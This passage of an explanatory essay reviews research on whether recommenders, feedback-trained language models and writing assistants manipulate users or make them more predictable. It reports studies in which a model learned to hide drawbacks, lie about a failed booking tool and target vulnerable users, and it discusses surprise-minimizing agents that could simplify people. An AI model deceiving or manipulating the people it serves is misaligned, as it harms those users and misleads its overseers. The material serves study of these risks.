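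Designers can't observe real users' preferences, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from users' past choices. This model correctly ranked the long-term recommenders with and without the penalty. But when the researchers also used it to train the recommenders, it overestimated the unpenalized one's combined score by more than a factor of two.

The penalty can also count welcome changes as harmful. If a recommender introduces someone to jazz and they come to love it, their preferences have moved away from both standards. Krueger and colleagues prefer to remove the incentive to change people without adding an incentive to keep them the same, since people should be able to change their minds in response to good arguments.

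Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which the long-term recommender would act on its incentive. They write that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". CITRIS, a University of California research center, said in a news item that the study had revealed that certain recommender systems try to manipulate users, but the study did not examine real recommender systems.

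### Language models and the people who rate them

Developers can also train language models on ratings from users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model this way, using other language models as the users. In one setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. In another setting, the model's booking tool failed, and the model learned to lie about the failure or to talk the user out of the trip.

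The researchers call the smoking scenario unrealistic, but they also found that a model can learn to manipulate people selectively. In simulated therapy conversations where only 2% of users were vulnerable, it learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful wishes while treating everyone else normally. The model was rewarded for good ratings, not for making users predictable. But a surprise-minimizing assistant might likewise simplify the behavior of only the people who were easiest to influence, and a developer who checked only the average user could miss it.

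Researchers have deliberately made real people more predictable to a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers ask people which of two behaviors they prefer and use the answers to infer what people want. The method assumes a formula for how people choose, and it can learn the wrong goals if they choose differently. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to get people to choose according to the formula, instead of taking the usual approach of looking for a better one.

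The participants compared routes for a delivery vehicle that gained points for collecting coins and reaching a goal, and lost points for moving. One formula assumes people prefer the route that has earned more points so far, and the other assumes they prefer the route with the better decisions. The formulas can predict different preferences when one vehicle picks up a coin while driving away from the goal and the other drives straight toward the goal but hasn't reached it yet.

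The researchers tried showing people the relevant numbers, teaching them a formula and rewording the question. Showing the numbers and teaching a formula each made people's choices fit the intended formula significantly better. The researchers measured fit by cross-entropy, the model's average surprise. Rewording the question had a significant effect only in some cases.

The aim was to change how people expressed their preferences without changing what they wanted. People who had learned the points formula followed it more closely, which made their choices easier to predict, but systems that learned the goal from those choices performed comparatively poorly. In a new game with a spaceship, people who had learned the points formula still followed it, but those who had learned the other formula didn't, possibly because they were tired.

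This is direct evidence that people's answers can be made to fit a model, at least in a short game. The researchers chose the methods, though, so it doesn't show that a learning system would find them.

### What experiments on platforms have found

Some of the best evidence that a recommender can change people's opinions comes from X. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned 4,965 users in the United States to a chronological feed or the algorithm's feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithm became more conservative on several current issues. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. They also started following more conservative activists.

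Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction, partly because people kept following the accounts they had found through it. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this could explain why an earlier experiment that switched off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram found no political effects. If so, finding no change after switching an algorithm off doesn't prove that it never changed anyone.

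But the X experiment found no significant effect on partisanship or on hostility between the parties' supporters, which counts against the idea that the algorithm drives people to extremes, at least within seven weeks. The experiment also didn't measure whether people became easier to predict, and someone who moves from the left to the center may become harder to predict.

Better recommendations seem to spread out viewing on Netflix. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) analyzed an experiment with 8.5 million subscribers over 60 days in 2025. Some subscribers kept the old recommender, while others received each improvement as Netflix introduced it. The improvements increased viewing, made people rely more on recommendations, and shifted viewing from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles.

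Aridor and colleagues, who all worked for Netflix, explain this with a model. A weak recommender suggests hits when it can't predict what someone would like, and a stronger one does so less often because it can infer more from the same data. On this account, Netflix got more engagement by learning people's tastes, without having to change them. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates that random recommendations would reduce engagement on Netflix by 16% and hardly increase variety. It also estimates that the current system makes viewing much more varied than the kind of algorithm Netflix used ten years earlier would.

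However, viewing can be spread across many titles even if each person watches very little variety. Suppose four people watch films from four genres:

| What they watch | Variety within each person's viewing | Variety across all viewing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone watches all four genres equally | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Each person watches only their own favorite genre | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Everyone watches the same genre | 0 bits | 0 bits |

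A recommender that gave each person a favorite genre would make them easier to predict without reducing the overall variety of viewing. Aridor and colleagues measured how viewing was spread across titles, so their results don't rule this out.

Recommenders still leave a lot about people unpredicted, and asking people can sometimes predict their tastes better than an algorithm does. In *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), people guessed how they would rate films. For ratings given at least 30 days later, their guesses correlated at 0.69 with the actual ratings, compared with 0.55 for a standard recommender algorithm and 0.44 for the film site MovieLens. The recommenders did as well or better at ranking films over long gaps, though few people remained in those comparisons.

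### More predictable writing

The evidence of lost variety is clearer in what people write with software. In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) had 109 people each write captions for 12 photographs on a phone keyboard. The keyboard always showed three suggested words, showed them only when its confidence was high, or never showed any. The researchers counted a word as predictable if the three suggestions, shown or hidden, included it before the writer typed its first letter.

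When suggestions were always visible, 61% of the words in captions were predictable, compared with 55% without suggestions. These captions also had about one fewer unpredictable word each. People sometimes seemed to replace a specific word with a suggested one, such as "hitter" with "man". The suggestions may also have led them to skip words. Someone about to write "green tennis court" might see "tennis" suggested and leave out "green".

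People mostly liked the suggestions and made fewer typos with them. Arnold and colleagues warn that commercial keyboards may not have effects of the same size. They measured what people wrote while using the keyboard, not whether their habits changed afterwards. In a dissertation, Arnold (2020) found that suggesting whole phrases made writing even more predictable than suggesting single words did, and that positively slanted suggestions led people to write more positive things.

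AI assistants can have a larger influence, because they can write or rewrite a whole text. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) had three of them rewrite personal stories, then measured the predictability of the results as their perplexity under an older language model, GPT-2. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the average surprise in bits. The original stories had a perplexity of 22.8, or about 4.5 bits per word or piece of a word. Rewriting lowered it to 17.7 with GPT-5.4, 20.7 with Claude Sonnet and 21.8 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The largest reduction is a little under 0.4 bits, so most of the unpredictability remained.

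People who write with language models also tend to produce work that is more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarizes several controlled studies. In one, Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a language model made individual stories better but more alike. In another, Padmakumar and He found that writing with a model made people's argumentative essays less diverse. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) distinguishes the creativity of a single work from the diversity of works by different people. A writer may therefore be right to feel that an assistant has helped, even if writing in general becomes more uniform.

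In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) looked for such effects outside the laboratory, in Reddit stories, local news articles and abstracts of computer science papers. In all three, the complexity of people's writing varied less after the release of ChatGPT. Greater AI use also predicted later falls in variation on Reddit and in the abstracts, but not in the news articles. The variation in the abstracts had already been declining before ChatGPT.

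In a separate test, language models polished texts that people had written before ChatGPT existed. The polishing reduced the variance in complexity by 21–50% while largely preserving the meaning. This makes it more plausible that AI caused some of the decline.

Even so, more uniform writing on a website doesn't prove that people have changed. If someone posts a story that an assistant wrote, the story may be more predictable even if the person who posted it is not. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) notes a related gap in the research, since most of the studies it reviews compare text written only by AI with text written only by people. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) reports that diversity also declines when developers train models on text that other models wrote. Text could therefore become more uniform through training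 data even if people's own habits stayed the same.

### Side effect or objective

Arnold and colleagues' keyboard made writing more predictable, although it was not rewarded for doing so. Its developers had trained it on existing captions, and it displayed the words it calculated to be most likely, which reduced variety as a side effect. In slides about recommender systems, Franklin (2022) similarly says that narrow recommendations make users more predictable, though this is "often unintended".

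Suppose instead that developers trained a keyboard to maximize the accuracy of its predictions over the next year. If someone usually wrote "hitter", the ordinary keyboard would learn to suggest that word. The new one might keep suggesting "man", even if this caused some errors at first, if it would eventually lead the person to use "man" for everyone. Both keyboards could make writing equally predictable for a while, so measuring the writing alone wouldn't distinguish them. Researchers could compare two keyboards that differed only in whether their training rewarded later accuracy, much as Krueger and colleagues compared training methods.

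Better predictions can reduce narrowing when it is a side effect of poor predictions, as they seem to have done on Netflix. But if a system gains when people later become more predictable, a more capable version may find new ways to make them so, although it will also have less to gain if it can already predict them well.

Recommenders that maximize clicks fall between these cases, because predictability helps them only when it leads to clicks. The news feed has the following results with different readers:

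| Reader | Days with a click | Entropy of clicks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wants any of four topics, equally often | 25% | 0.81 bits |
| Wants politics on 97% of days | 97% | 0.19 bits |
| Says each morning which topic they want | 100% | 0 bits |
| Never clicks | 0% | 0 bits |

A feed that maximizes clicks has an incentive to keep its readers interested, whereas one that only minimizes surprise would do just as well if they lost interest completely. The surprise-minimizing feed therefore has a more direct incentive to simplify people than the recommenders Russell described. But it has no particular incentive to make them spend more time reading, so we can infer little about what a surprise-minimizing agent would do from evidence that a platform increases engagement.

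How well the training results carry over depends on the agent. Like Carroll and colleagues' long-term recommender, SMiRL agents learn by reinforcement from later rewards, so they could discover the same kind of strategy if people's preferences could shift towards more predictable ones. An active inference agent plans with a model, so it might not need trial and error to find the strategy, but its model would have to represent people's preferences as something its actions could change. Its own preferences and the value it places on information could also make it less likely to choose that strategy.

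More predictable writing could even leave such an agent with less information. Sourati and colleagues found that when language models polish a text, they weaken some of the signals that reveal its author's personality or politics. If everyone's messages sounded alike, a home assistant could predict the next word more easily, but it might be less able to tell from a message that someone was lonely.
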